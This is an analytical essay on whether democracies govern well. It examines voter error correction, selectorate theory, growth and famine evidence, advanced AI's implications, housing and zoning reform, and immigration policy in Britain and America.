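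A simple model shows how voters who know nothing about policy can still do better than chance. Suppose half of all possible governments are good and half are bad. A bad government has a 70% chance of presiding over a bad term, and a good one has a 30% chance. Voters re-elect the government after a good term and replace it with one chosen at random after a bad term. Over the long run, the country has a good government 70% of the time, compared with 50% if voters tossed a coin at each election.

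Luck makes this worse. Droughts and ruined tourist seasons might affect results so much that a bad government has only a 55% chance of a bad term, and a good government has a 45% chance of one. The country would then have a good government only 55% of the time. So even if all the evidence that voters punish governments for bad luck is sound, it weakens the argument without destroying it.

The model's other assumptions matter more. If both main parties would make the same mistake, voters can't correct it by replacing one with the other. The harm also has to appear while the people responsible are still in office. A government that underfunds bridge maintenance may be out of office by the time a bridge collapses, and voters will then blame its successor.

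Elections would be valuable even if voters learned nothing from them, because they let a country change its rulers without a civil war. A council of experts might choose better policies in a typical year, but its supporters would have to explain how anyone could remove it if it started choosing badly.

### What leaders do for half the country

Error correction works by removing bad leaders. Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003, explains why even selfish leaders might govern well to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to keep power. In a democracy this coalition is around half the voters, and in a dictatorship it may be a few generals and officials.

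Suppose a country has a million residents, all of them voters, and its leader has $100 million to spend. The leader can divide the money among supporters or spend it on clean water worth $300 to each resident.

- A dictator who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $100,000. Clean water would be worth only $300 to each, so the dictator hands out the money.
- An elected leader who needs 500,000 supporters can give each of them only $200. Clean water is the better offer, and the other half of the country gets it too.

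The elected leader may be no kinder than the dictator. Bribing half a million people is just expensive.

The size of the selectorate also affects loyalty. If a dictator needs 1,000 supporters and can draw them from a million people, each supporter is easy to replace. A supporter who defects to a rival has little chance of being among the rival's own 1,000, so the dictator can keep most supporters loyal fairly cheaply and pocket the rest of the money. A king who needs 1,000 of 2,000 nobles has to treat them better, because each noble would have an even chance of a place under the next king.

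The same example shows where elected leaders still go wrong. If clean water were worth $150 to each resident, providing it would bring the country $150 million of benefit at a cost of $100 million. But the leader could win more support by giving $200 each to half the residents. Under majority rule, a public good has to be worth about twice its cost before it wins more support than handing out the money. The leader also has no reason to spend on people without a vote, such as foreigners and future generations, unless they happen to benefit from something voters want.

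Voters must also notice the benefits they are getting. They see clean water every day, but they may see nothing when a policy prevents a disaster. Rationally ignorant voters might reward a leader more for $200 in cash than for a protection worth $1,000. Selectorate theory therefore supports democracy most strongly on problems whose solutions are visible.

### Growth and famine

Some evidence suggests that democracy improves results. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues estimated its effect on growth, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They measured changes within each country, because rich democracies might have been rich before they were democratic. They also controlled for each country's income over the previous four years, because countries often become democratic during an economic slump, and an ordinary recovery could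 look like a benefit of democracy. In effect, they compared countries that became democratic with countries that had similar recent economic histories but did not become democratic.

"Democracy Does Cause Growth" found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20% after 25 years, with a range of uncertainty from about 7% to 35%. The 20% estimate amounts to roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is substantial. The paper reached a similar estimate using waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict when a country would become democratic. This is a useful check because a country's own slump is less likely to cause a wave abroad. But waves also bring other changes. Eastern Europe, for instance, acquired elections and market economies at about the same time.

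The study seriously weakens the claim that autocracy delivers better results. A country considering autocracy should expect growth closer to the average autocracy's than to China's. The study is weaker evidence about whether rich democracies will handle new problems well, because most of the countries that changed their system of government were poor or middle-income. Acemoglu also does not treat shared prosperity as automatic. In a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he discusses why liberal democracy's post-war formula for it broke down.

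The evidence on famine is more striking, but it covers a narrower question. Sen's claim that democracies with a free press avoid substantial famines relies heavily on India. Millions of people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, and India has had nothing on that scale since independence. China, with no opposition parties or free newspapers, had a famine between 1958 and 1961 that killed tens of millions.

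Critics have offered counterexamples, such as Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, both of which had elected governments. Defenders can reply that these democracies were weak, or that too few people died for the events to count as substantial famines. Each reply is reasonable, but if defenders exclude enough awkward cases this way, their rule becomes true by definition.

Sen himself identified a more important limit. He and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that ordinary hunger and disease killed so many more people in India than in China that the excess surpassed the toll of China's famine about every eight years. Indian newspapers and opposition parties would have made a famine politically disastrous for the government, but they put much less pressure on it over children who were always underfed. So elections and a free press seem to work well against sudden, visible disasters but much less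 well against harms people have grown used to.

### Whether the arguments survive advanced AI

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, think that these arguments mostly hold up in a world with advanced AI. They defend what they call long-term liberalism, the view that markets and democratic government should manage even a future of very rapid growth and space colonisation. Institutions would need to adapt, perhaps radically, but the basic mechanisms would stay. They compare people who expect AI to overwhelm democracy with Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but failed to foresee that wages would rise and elected governments would build welfare states.

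Goldstein and Salib also emphasise that alternatives to democracy have to be better in practice. They imagine a small, well-meaning group that might seize power and achieve 50% of the value of the best possible future. If the group has a 20% chance of success and failure is worth nothing, the plan is worth 10% on average. A democracy certain to achieve 45% would be much better. They chose these numbers themselves, and assuming certainty strongly favours democracy, but democracy would still be better with only a 23% chance of reaching 45%.

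They concede that Condorcet's argument gets weaker if new technology lets individuals make very accurate predictions, because combining their votes then adds little. A bigger problem may be that if most voters consult the same few AI systems, their mistakes will be highly correlated, and the electorate will be about as reliable as the systems. That reliability could be very high, but it would come from the systems and not from majority rule.

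Advanced AI somewhat strengthens two other arguments for democracy. One is that democracy makes promises credible. An elite that fears revolt can offer to share its wealth, but the poor have little reason to believe the offer will outlast the threat. Giving them the vote is harder to take back. Goldstein and Salib admit that it is hard to say whether AI will make revolt more or less likely, but they think peaceful commitments become more valuable as weapons get more destructive. The other argument is that democracy lets people with different values compromise, which would matter more if AI systems with goals of their own joined society.

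On public goods, they see no obvious reason why selectorate theory should stop applying. There is one, though, and they discuss it elsewhere. In Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a podcast episode about their paper, the topics include how loyal AI bureaucrats and soldiers could free an autocrat from needing human supporters. In the example above, a dictator who needed ten people could give each of them $10 million and ignore everyone else. This wouldn't change the incentives of a leader who still had to win elections, but it would make it easier for a leader to stop holding them. (The paper does answer the related worry that citizens will lose influence when AI does their work, mainly by arguing that voters would demand redistribution.)

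Goldstein and Salib think democracy gains most from its ability to correct errors. They argue that the future will be more uncertain than the past, so governments will make more mistakes, and that long-lived dictators could entrench bad policies for longer. The ability to reverse mistakes should therefore become more valuable. But this shows only that error correction would be more valuable if it worked. They don't discuss how quickly it would have to work, and some errors with AI might be irreversible.

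Elections are slow to replace bad governments, even when voters are good at judging results. In the model above, if governments' records are as informative as in its first version, a country that starts with a bad government has only a 35% chance of having a good one after the next election. The chance rises to 53% after two elections and 61% after three, which could take up to twelve years with four-year terms. By comparison, AI went from matching the best high-school mathematicians in mid-2025 to having helped prove the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026, about sixteen months later.

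The comparison with Marx has the same weakness. He published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, and British women did not get the vote on equal terms with men until 1928. Much of the correction that Goldstein and Salib admire took two or three generations. The delay was tolerable because industrialisation was also slow, and because a government that neglected factory workers in one decade could usually do better in the next.

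Democracies can act between elections. A parliament can replace a prime minister within days, courts can block an order, and a leader who expects to lose votes may change course before the next election. Autocracies are not reliably faster, since officials who fear the ruler may hide bad news. Goldstein and Salib could build a reply from these points, but they would need to show that legislatures and agencies can recognise a dangerous AI policy and stop it before the damage spreads. The reform they develop in most detail addresses a real but separate problem, which is how to prevent easily copied AI voters from outvoting humans.

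## Housing

Many of the richest cities in the democratic world have too few homes, and their governments have taken decades to start doing much about it. Critics of democracy treat this as one of their best examples of democratic failure. It is one of the easiest to check, because democracies differ greatly in how much they build, a few have changed their rules, and some towns record who objects to a new block of flats.

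### How a town comes to block new homes

The economist William Fischel gave the standard explanation in 2001. His "homevoter" hypothesis treats homeowners as voters who are protecting an investment. With the wider theory of local control that goes with it, the explanation has four steps:

1. Land-use rules limit what people can build on their own land. In the median Californian city or suburb, 84% of residential land allows only detached houses. Anything bigger needs special permission, which creates a veto point.
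2. In the United States, local governments write most of these rules. A suburb that allows flats gets all the extra traffic and noise, while the benefit of lower rents spreads across the whole region.
3. A house is usually its owner's largest asset, and nobody sells insurance against the neighbourhood getting worse. Owners therefore have a strong reason to oppose anything that might lower its value.
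4. Most of the people who would live in the new homes currently live somewhere else, so they have no vote in the town.

Suppose a block of flats would cost each of 40 nearby households $10,000 in property value and lost quiet, and would lower rents by $2 a year for each of 500,000 tenant households in the region. The tenants would gain $1 million every year in total, while the neighbours would lose $400,000. But each neighbour has far more at stake than each tenant, and so has more reason to spend an evening at the town hall.

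The would-be residents have much more than $2 at stake, but they are an excluded party. Unlike most excluded parties, they are also unidentified. Someone who would have rented one of the flats in five years has no idea that a planning board is deciding the matter tonight. So a town can give every resident an equal vote, follow the majority, and still ignore the people who would gain most.

### Who turns up

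Most towns around Boston record the name and address of everyone who speaks at a public meeting in the meeting's minutes. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, used these minutes to study planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns between 2015 and 2017. They looked at every hearing about a project with more than one home and matched most of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter list.

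The speakers were 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other voters. About 57% were men, compared with 49% of voters. They had lived at their address longer and voted about twice as often. In Arlington, the one town where the researchers checked property records, tenants were 39% of the population but 22% of the speakers. Of the comments, 63% opposed the project, 14.6% supported it, and the rest were neutral.

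In 2010, Massachusetts held a referendum on repealing a law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. In the towns that Einstein and colleagues studied, 56% voted to keep it. Even in Cambridge, where 80% voted to keep the law, only 40% of comments at meetings supported new housing.

To some extent, this is probably a small, unrepresentative group overruling the majority. But the referendum was about a general law, and some of the objectors may well have voted for it, since a person can sincerely favour affordable housing and still oppose the building across the road. The speakers' age did not predict which side they took, so younger speakers would not necessarily have been more supportive of new homes. A hearing about a single building mostly attracts the people it would bother. State law adds to this by requiring towns to send notices to the owners of neighbouring land,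 while the people who might move in receive none.

### What voters believe

In Bet On It's *NIMBY Is Economic Illiteracy* (NIMBY stands for "not in my backyard"), Caplan instead argues that the main cause is that much of the public doesn't believe building more homes makes homes cheaper. If so, the problem is voter competence, and moving the decision away from town halls would not solve it.

His best evidence comes from *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing*, in which Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija (2024) report three surveys of people in American cities and suburbs. They asked respondents what would happen to prices and rents if their region's housing stock grew by much more than usual, typically 10% in five years. Only about a third expected prices to fall, and at least as many expected them to rise. The same people reasoned quite well about other markets.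 For example, 85% correctly predicted how a shortage of new cars would affect the price of used ones.

Homeowners and tenants made similar predictions, so the mistake doesn't seem to be an excuse for self-interest. More than half of the homeowners said they wanted lower prices and rents in their city. This counts against Fischel's argument, although people may say this to a pollster and feel differently about their own house.

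The surveys support Caplan less than they first appear to. When Nall and colleagues asked the same people again, their answers about housing supply were barely more consistent than guesses. Beliefs about supply were also only weakly related to whether people supported allowing more homes. Beliefs that people make up on the spot seem unlikely to be the basis for fifty years of strict zoning.

Respondents were much more consistent about whom to blame. They named developers and landlords, and rarely the homeowners and activists whom most researchers hold responsible. In another survey by the same team, more than 85% supported rent control, while proposals to allow more market-rate homes were among the least popular. This is a serious problem for reformers who want to move decisions from towns to states, because a state government that did what its voters asked might well cap rents without allowing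 more market-rate homes.

### What the shortage costs

For several years, the most famous estimate of the damage came from *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2019). They argued that strict housing rules in places like New York and San Francisco had kept workers out of the most productive cities, and that this had lowered American economic growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009. They estimated that the country's output in 2009 would have been 3.7% higher if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had regulated housing like the median American city.

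Caplan noticed that these numbers were inconsistent, as he explains in Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*. Output in their data grew by 0.795% a year, and their reform raised that rate by 36.3%, to about 1.08%. Over 45 years, the difference compounds to 14%, not 3.7%. Hsieh and Moretti agreed, so for a while the cost of bad zoning seemed nearly four times what they had reported.

The economist Brian Greaney then tried to reproduce the result. In a comment that the same journal published, Greaney (2026) reports that the model predicted the reform would *lower* output, but mistakes in the original code had hidden this. The result also depended on the units used to count people. With that fixed, the reform raised output, but by about a hundredth of the original 3.7%. Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023), by the economist Salim Furth, gives the figure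 as 0.02%. Furth explains that the gain is so small because the model assumes each extra worker in a city is worth a little less than the last. In the model, people who move to San Francisco lower wages there and raise them in the places they left, and the two effects nearly cancel.

Hsieh rejected the criticism, arguing that Greaney had ignored effects across the whole economy that remove the dependence on units. Furth pointed out that this doesn't answer the charge about the code. One reader of Bet On It's *Hsieh Replies to Greaney* thought 0.02% was absurd too, because if 5% of Americans moved somewhere that paid them 5% more, output would rise by 0.25%, over ten times as much. That seems a reasonable doubt about the model, but it comes nowhere near supporting an estimate of 14%, or even 3.7%. Furth also cites research attributing at least half of the pay gap between American cities to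 differences in who lives there, so people who moved would not gain the whole gap.

The loss to the national economy is therefore very uncertain, and may be small. High rents harm tenants whatever the size of that loss, because they mostly move money from tenants to owners, which barely affects total output. Nall and colleagues cite an estimate that regulation has tripled house prices in the most restricted American cities.

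Some economists doubt even that housing rules explain much of the difference between cities. If they did, rising incomes should raise prices more and construction less in cities with strict rules. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland looked for this pattern across American cities and did not find it. Furth objected that a city's income growth depends on how much housing it allows, which would make the comparison unreliable. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) reject his objection in *Response to Furth (2025)*. A city that changes its own rules offers a more direct test.

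### Auckland

Until 2010, seven councils each set the rules for their own part of Auckland, New Zealand's largest city. Parliament then merged them into one council and required it to write a single plan. *Causes and Consequences of Zoning Reform in Auckland* (Greenaway-McGrevy, 2024) describes what followed. The council asked the national government to appoint an independent panel to hear objections, in return for limits on later appeals. The panel recommended allowing more homes than the council had proposed. Elected councillors had 20 working days to vote on its recommendations, and accepted some and rejected others. From November 2016, the plan allowed denser housing on about three quarters of the city's residential land.

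Over the next seven years, Auckland issued permits for about 112,000 homes, equal to 21% of the homes it had in 2016. Some replaced older houses, but by early 2024 the number of homes had still grown by around 80,000, or 15%. Rents rose more slowly than in almost every other New Zealand city.

The economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm called this a myth in Fresh Economic Thinking's *The Auckland myth*. Their target was a study that compared rezoned areas with the rest of Auckland and credited the plan with 21,808 extra permits in five years. They made three main criticisms:

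- The study left out permits from a separate programme that began in 2013. Adding them back removes the sudden change in 2016.
- It assumed that, without the reform, building would have followed a straight line. If the line is allowed to curve, the effect falls to about 4,500.
- Building also boomed in Wellington, which they said had not rezoned.

The criticism of the straight line is sound, and Murray and Helm admit that extending a curve that far is unreliable too. The other criticisms are weaker. Auckland's 2013 programme let developers build under the draft of the new plan, so its permits were partly an early effect of the reform, not a sign of what would have happened without it. Lower Hutt, part of the Wellington area, began its own large rezoning in 2016.

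Murray and Helm wrote that the reform could not be properly judged until someone had carefully compared Auckland with similar cities. Greenaway-McGrevy has since done this, using a weighted average of other New Zealand cities that matched Auckland before the reform. *Dispelling myths* (Donovan and Maltman, 2024), which defends the research, reports that this method gives an even larger effect of 43,500 extra permits in six years. A similar comparison suggests that rents were 28% lower than they would otherwise have been. That figure may be too high, because New Zealand closed its borders during the pandemic and Auckland normally receives a large share of immigrants. But the plan very likely caused at least some of the increase in permits and reduction in rents.

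An elected parliament, an elected council and an appointed panel greatly increased building in a city where most of the electorate had long had the vote. The old interests still had influence, though, and many of the attractive inner suburbs stayed protected from redevelopment.

### National rules in Japan, state rules in America

Japan has never given local residents as much say over construction as some other countries do. National law defines 13 types of zone, and local governments choose among them when they draw their zoning maps. Even the strictest residential zone allows small blocks of flats. If a building follows the rules, the builder can generally expect a permit without having to persuade the neighbours. In 2014, builders started about 142,000 homes in Tokyo, more than in the whole of England, which had about four times as many people. The comparison somewhat overstates Tokyo's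 advantage, because the Japanese knock down and replace houses unusually often. Even so, Tokyo's record is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters will always stop construction.

American states have started to take back some of the power they gave to towns. California made it much easier for homeowners to add a small second home to their property, and annual permits for these rose from under 2,000 in 2016 to more than 20,000 in 2022. It probably helped that the people who profited were ordinary homeowners and not developers.

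Two laws from 2025 go further. In June, California exempted most new housing inside its cities from a 1970 environmental law that opponents had often used to delay projects. In October, it overrode local zoning near major public transport stops in its most urban counties, allowing buildings of up to nine storeys beside the busiest stations. Los Angeles City Council voted to oppose the second law and the mayor asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. This is roughly what the theory of local control predicts, because city residents vote in both city and state elections, but state politicians also have to consider people who can't afford to live in the city.

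The law on public transport stops took effect only in July 2026, and cities can postpone it in some places. A few months of applications can't show how many homes it will produce, and interest rates and building costs will also affect the number. Earlier American reforms suggest that the gains may be modest. One study of more than a thousand cities found that looser rules increased the housing supply by only 0.8% within three to nine years. *Reply to "A Critique of an Urban Studies Article"* (Stacy, Freemark and Lo, 2026) continues a dispute with critics over how to measure such reforms. Most of those reforms, however, were much smaller than Auckland's.

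### Singapore

People who think less democracy would mean more housing usually point to Singapore. It holds regular elections, but one party has governed since 1959 and restricts its opponents and the press. In 1960 the government set up a housing board, and in 1966 it gave itself broad powers to buy land compulsorily, often well below market price. Nearly four in five residents now live in flats the board built, and about nine in ten households own their home, usually on a 99-year lease.

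Singapore's housing programme is an extraordinary achievement that depended partly on landowners being weak. It shows that a capable state can house almost everyone if existing owners can't stop it. An American or British government that tried to buy land on the same terms would lose in court or at the next election.

Singapore's housing record doesn't show that a country can get the same result by giving up elections. Hong Kong is less democratic than Singapore, and its government also controls the land, yet it has long had some of the least affordable housing in the world. Vienna has competitive elections, and about half of its residents live in municipal or subsidised homes. Singapore's government also responds to voters. In 2011, when housing costs were a major complaint, the ruling party had its worst result since independence. It then replaced the housing minister and increased the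 supply of new flats to about 25,000 a year.

Singapore didn't solve the problem of excluded parties either. About three in ten people there are foreigners without permanent residence, who can't buy the board's new flats. Hundreds of thousands of migrant workers live in dormitories.

### Where the fault lies

The level of government that makes housing decisions seems to matter most. Auckland began to build after its councils merged, and construction also rose in France when the state forced small municipalities to plan together, according to research that Greenaway-McGrevy cites. He adds that a merger may not be necessary. Having a national policy isn't always enough, since England has one but its councils still decide most large applications case by case, which gives objectors a chance to stop each one. Moving decisions to a higher level probably helps most when it produces a general rule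 that builders can rely on, as in Japan.

Who turns up also matters, but making it easier to attend does not help much. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, found that when local governments ended remote participation, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change. Choosing the participants may work better. Lower Hutt consulted a representative panel of citizens, and two thirds of its members supported denser housing. But the public may not welcome this approach. In a survey of 13,619 people in 57 cities, de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer found that respondents preferred to hear from homeowners and long-term residents.

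Voters deserve some of the blame, mainly for the remedies they prefer. Auckland and California reformed despite voters' confusion about supply, but that confusion means politicians who allow more building can't count on much gratitude. The benefits also arrive slowly, often after the next election. New Zealand introduced national rules for denser housing in 2021 with the support of both main parties, but the National Party withdrew its support in 2023, a few months before it won power.

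The problem comes largely from giving a small electorate control over something that matters a great deal to people outside it, rather than from democracy as such. The reforms that worked best made the electorate larger, while critics of voters usually recommend making it smaller.

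## Immigration

Critics cite immigration as a failure of democracy for opposite reasons. Some say that governments let in far more people than voters wanted, while others say that voters keep out people whose arrival would make the world much richer. Each complaint could be partly true, but a policy that satisfied the first group would look like an even worse failure to the second. Whether immigration policy has failed depends on what the right policy would be, and critics don't agree on that, whereas almost everyone who argues about housing agrees that the richest cities have too few homes.

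### Sixteen years of British promises

Britain is the restrictionists' best case. In 2010 the Conservative Party promised to cut net migration, the number of people arriving minus the number leaving, to "tens of thousands a year". It repeated the target in 2015 and 2017, and in 2019 it promised that overall numbers would fall. It formed the government, alone or with partners, after all four elections.

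The figures below come from Migration Information Source's *Chasing Public Opinion, UK Immigration Policy Has Swung Cyclically*, except for the last two rows, which come from the ONS's *Long-term international migration, provisional*, released on 26 November 2026.

| Period | Net migration | Policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 329,000 | Target in force, but citizens of the European Union (EU) can move to Britain freely |
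| 2020 | 93,000 | Pandemic, and the last year of free movement |
| Year to March 2023 | 944,000 | New visas for care workers; most foreign students can bring their families |
| Year to June 2025 | 204,000 | Limits on families; higher salary thresholds |
| Year to June 2026 | 77,000 | Care visas closed; further limits on skilled workers |

At its peak, net migration was more than nine times the limit the Conservatives had set. Ford (2024) writes in *Changing Attitudes, Changing Coalitions* that even before Britain left the EU, politicians in both main parties tended to accept more migration than voters preferred.

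Most British adults want less immigration, according to polls for groups on both sides of the debate. Migration Watch UK campaigns for lower immigration, and its *Public Attitudes to Migration* reported a November 2025 poll in which 61% of adults thought net migration was too high and 8% thought it was too low. In March 2026, Number Cruncher's *British Future Immigration Attitudes Tracker*, produced for a think tank more sympathetic to immigrants, found that 55% of 3,003 adults wanted less immigration.

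Thomas concludes that Britain is a "Potemkin democracy", which keeps its elections and manifestos while power lies elsewhere. Restrictionists can add that mistakes in immigration policy are unusually hard to correct, because a new government can repeal a bad tax but can't decently expel hundreds of thousands of people who came legally and built their lives in the country. If voters never agreed to their arrival, changing the policy later does little to make up for not asking them first.

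This complaint is serious, but voters' wishes are more complicated than the target. In the British Future tracker, even the most sceptical groups supported keeping or increasing migration to fill jobs in fields such as healthcare and engineering. British Future (2025) also reported that Britons on balance cared more about having the system under control than about getting numbers as low as possible. Similarly, people often want less public spending in total but defend most individual programmes. A government that followed public opinion on each type of visa could easily exceed the total migration the same public wanted.

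Net migration is also an odd thing to promise to reduce, because it includes Britons moving in and out. In the latest year, 137,000 more British citizens left than arrived, though the ONS warns that its estimate for Britons is less certain than usual. If as many Britons had arrived as left, net migration would have been 214,000 and the government would have missed the old target. Thompson and Jones report in *Net migration levels fall to lowest levels in almost three decades* that 738,000 people moved to Britain that year. About 557,000 did so in 2013, when the government was missing the target. Someone who wanted fewer arrivals could reasonably feel that no government had yet kept the promise.

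### The gains that voters turn down

Many economists complain that countries restrict immigration too much. A worker who moves from a poor country to a rich one can often earn several times as much for similar work. In *Economics and Emigration*, Clemens (2011) collected four estimates of what the world would gain if every country removed its barriers to migration, ranging from 67% to 147% of world output. None of the estimates he found for removing the remaining barriers to trade in goods was much above 4%.

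Clemens checks these numbers with a rough calculation:

1. One billion people in rich countries earn $30,000 a year each, and six billion in poor countries earn $5,000. World income is $60 trillion.
2. Migrants may be less productive than natives, so each gains only 60% of the $25,000 gap, or $15,000.
3. The gain shrinks as more people move, so the average migrant gains $7,500.
4. If half the people in poor countries move, they gain about $23 trillion, or 38% of world income.

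No government will let the population of the rich world quadruple, but the first people to move would gain the most. If the gain per migrant falls steadily from $15,000 to zero over those three billion people, the first 300 million would together gain about $4.3 trillion, or 7% of world income. One study Clemens cites estimates a similar gain, 10%, if 7.3% of people in poor countries emigrate.

The size of the gain from migration depends on whether people in poor countries earn little because of where they live or because of what they can do. In one of the four studies, the gain falls from 96.5% of world output to 9.6% if migrants are only a fifth as productive as natives. Clemens thinks this is much too pessimistic, and has some good evidence. New Zealand chose some migrants from Tonga by lottery, so the winners were no more talented or ambitious than the losers. The winners gained only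 somewhat less than one would predict from the wage gap between the two countries.

Opponents worry about wages, public finances and institutions. The economists George Borjas and Lawrence Katz found that immigration had modestly lowered the pay of low-wage Americans, while others put the effect on the average worker at a few per cent at most. Clemens argues that this loss of pay does not reduce efficiency, because employers and customers gain what the workers lose. That is standard economics, but it won't satisfy the workers, who can vote and have no guarantee of compensation.

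He describes the overall effect on American public finances as very small, slightly positive for the federal government and slightly negative for states and cities. But the effect varies widely between migrants. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility estimated in 2024 that a migrant who arrives at 25 and earns an average wage pays the government more over a lifetime than they cost it, while a low-paid migrant costs more than they pay. People from the poorest countries have the most to gain by moving, and many of them would start in low-paid work.

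The bigger worry is about institutions. Rich countries may be rich partly because their people trust each other and their officials are honest. Large numbers of migrants from badly run states could conceivably erode that trust and honesty and make everyone poorer. *The New Economic Case for Migration Restrictions* (Clemens and Pritchett, 2016) models this danger, which depends on how much of their home country's low productivity migrants bring with them, how quickly they lose it, and how much both change as more migrants arrive. Given the available evidence, the best policy in the model was looser than today's but stopped short of open borders.

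In another version of the paper, Clemens and Pritchett write that such harm would arise only at rates of migration "orders of magnitude" above current ones. This is reassuring about modest increases, but the well-known estimates that world output would nearly double assume migration on an enormous scale, beyond what the evidence about institutions covers. The case for admitting considerably more people is therefore much stronger than the case for those estimates.

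### What correcting the facts changes

If voters are turning down large gains, they may be misinformed. Caplan's anti-foreign bias is one version of this idea. *Immigration and Redistribution* (Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva, 2023) tested what people knew about legal immigrants in their own country, using an early 2018 survey of 22,506 people born in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Britain or the United States.

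Respondents overestimated how many immigrants lived in their country. Americans guessed on average that legal immigrants were 36% of the population, and Italians guessed 26%, when the true figure in both countries was 10%. Swedes were the most accurate, guessing 27% when the true figure was 17.6%. Left-wing and right-wing respondents overestimated by the same amount, and in a separate American sample, paying people for accurate answers made no difference. Psychologists have found that people overestimate small shares of all kinds, so part of the error may have little to do with immigration. But respondents also thought immigrants were less educated and more often unemployed than they were, and they were generally less accurate about immigrants than about natives.

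Alesina and his colleagues then showed some respondents, chosen at random, a short video giving the true share of immigrants. The proportion who estimated the share to within one percentage point rose from 4% to 27%, but the proportion who said that immigration was not a problem rose by only 2.4 points, from about 25%. When the researchers questioned some of the Americans again a week or two later, the effect on their estimates had disappeared. A video about a day in the life of one hard-working immigrant increased support roughly twice as much, and its effects lasted, though they were still small.

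This is probably because people's views did not depend on the numbers in the first place. Respondents who thought there were more immigrants were no more hostile to immigration than anyone else. Hostility went with the belief that immigrants live off the welfare state. Some of that belief is mistaken as well. When Alesina and colleagues described two men who were identical except that one was an immigrant, many people in most of the countries thought that the immigrant would get more from the state or pay less tax. So voter competence is a real problem here, but teaching people the headline statistics would not do much about it. (Alesina and his colleagues do mention an American experiment in which learning five facts about immigrants made Republicans more supportive.)

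### Why governments let in more people than voters wanted

In 1995 the political scientist Gary Freeman offered an explanation similar to the one for housing, except that here the organised side favours newcomers. Employers who want foreign workers, and families who want to bring in relatives, gain a lot from each visa. The burdens, such as slightly lower wages or more crowded services, are spread thinly across everyone else. Employers and families therefore lobby for more immigration and meet little resistance.

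British care homes fit this account well. In 2022 they had an estimated 164,000 vacancies, and the government's migration advisers recommended opening a visa route for care workers. The government did so that February and issued more than 105,000 of the visas in 2023. It supervised employers so loosely that by the end of 2024 it had revoked the licences of more than 470 care companies, for reasons including fraud and exploitation. Voters benefited from the visas as well as employers, because the alternative was to pay care workers more, and voters would have had to fund that through taxes or fees.

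Thomas blames judges, activist lawyers and the European Convention on Human Rights. He has a point on asylum, since the Supreme Court ruled in November 2023 that the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda was unlawful. While Britain was in the EU, treaties also prevented it from capping migration from other member states. But neither explains the peak, which came after Britain had left, and since mid-2022 more EU citizens have left Britain than arrived. Most of the surge were students, workers and their families, whom ministers had chosen to admit.

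Ministers could make that choice because voters had come to care less about immigration. Migration Information Source distinguishes what people think about immigration, which changes slowly, from how much they care about it, which can change quickly. In September 2015, 56% of Britons named immigration as one of the country's most important issues. By 2019 fewer than 15% did, and the government was more receptive to employers short of workers. This also shows the limit of Freeman's theory, because the organised interests lost once voters started caring again.

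### Whether democracies change course

The correction was fast, with net migration falling by 92% in just over three years. According to LBC's *Net migration drops to lowest level since 1997*, a Conservative government began the restrictions in January 2024 by stopping most foreign students from bringing their families. Labour won that year's election, kept those rules and added its own. Some of the fall had other causes, such as earlier students finishing their courses and fewer people arriving from Ukraine and Hong Kong. But both parties clearly responded to what voters wanted, mainly by changing visa rules.

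Few people in Britain noticed that net migration was falling. In March 2026, more than two years into the fall, 49% of the public thought immigration had risen over the past year and only 16% thought it had fallen, according to British Future's *Britain thinks net migration is rising when it has actually fallen* (2026). Voters who don't think immigration has fallen can't reward a government for reducing it. Brussels Signal's *Immigration returns as biggest concern for British public* (2026) reported that immigration was again the public's biggest worry in May.

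The government may also have failed to address what bothered people most. Many voters worry chiefly about asylum seekers who cross the English Channel in small boats. They think asylum accounts for about a third of immigration, but the true figure is closer to a tenth. The boats are hard to stop because of legal obligations and because enforcement is difficult, so ministers cut work visas, which they could control. Voters still saw boats arriving on television, and care homes lost a supply of workers.

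The next reversal may already have begun. The Irish Times' *UK net migration falls to lowest level since 1997 excluding pandemic* (2026) reports that some Labour insiders think economic needs now drive policy under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, more than fear of the anti-immigration party Reform UK. Political scientists compare this pattern to a thermostat, because the public asks for less immigration when numbers rise and presses less for cuts when they fall. This is a kind of error correction, but if it works slowly, policy can overshoot in both directions. Foreign workers bear much of the harm. When the government revoked the care companies' licences, it left an estimated 39,000 of their staff facing an uncertain future.

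American opinion has swung even further. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who wanted less immigration rose from 28% in 2020 to 55% in 2024, as record numbers of people crossed the Mexican border. President Joe Biden restricted asylum in June 2024, and crossings fell. They fell much further after Donald Trump returned to office and began deporting people on a large scale. By mid-2025, only 30% of Americans wanted less immigration.

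Presidents made these changes largely by executive order because Congress has not overhauled the legal immigration system since 1990. In 2013 the Senate passed a broad reform by 68 votes to 32, but the House of Representatives never voted on it. Most Americans have long wanted to let people stay if their parents brought them to the country illegally as children, but Congress has not passed a law allowing it. On this issue the gap between opinion and policy is reversed, with the public more permissive than the law, and veto points are a likelier cause than lobbying by employers.

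### Whose gains count

The political scientist Alexander Kustov thinks that governments can escape these swings. In his book *In Our Interest* (2025), he argues that most voters want what is good for their country, rather than only for themselves, and are not implacably hostile to foreigners. They will accept immigration when they can see that it benefits the country. In his view, governments need policies whose benefits are obvious, such as admitting people with skills the country lacks, because explaining the benefits better is not enough.

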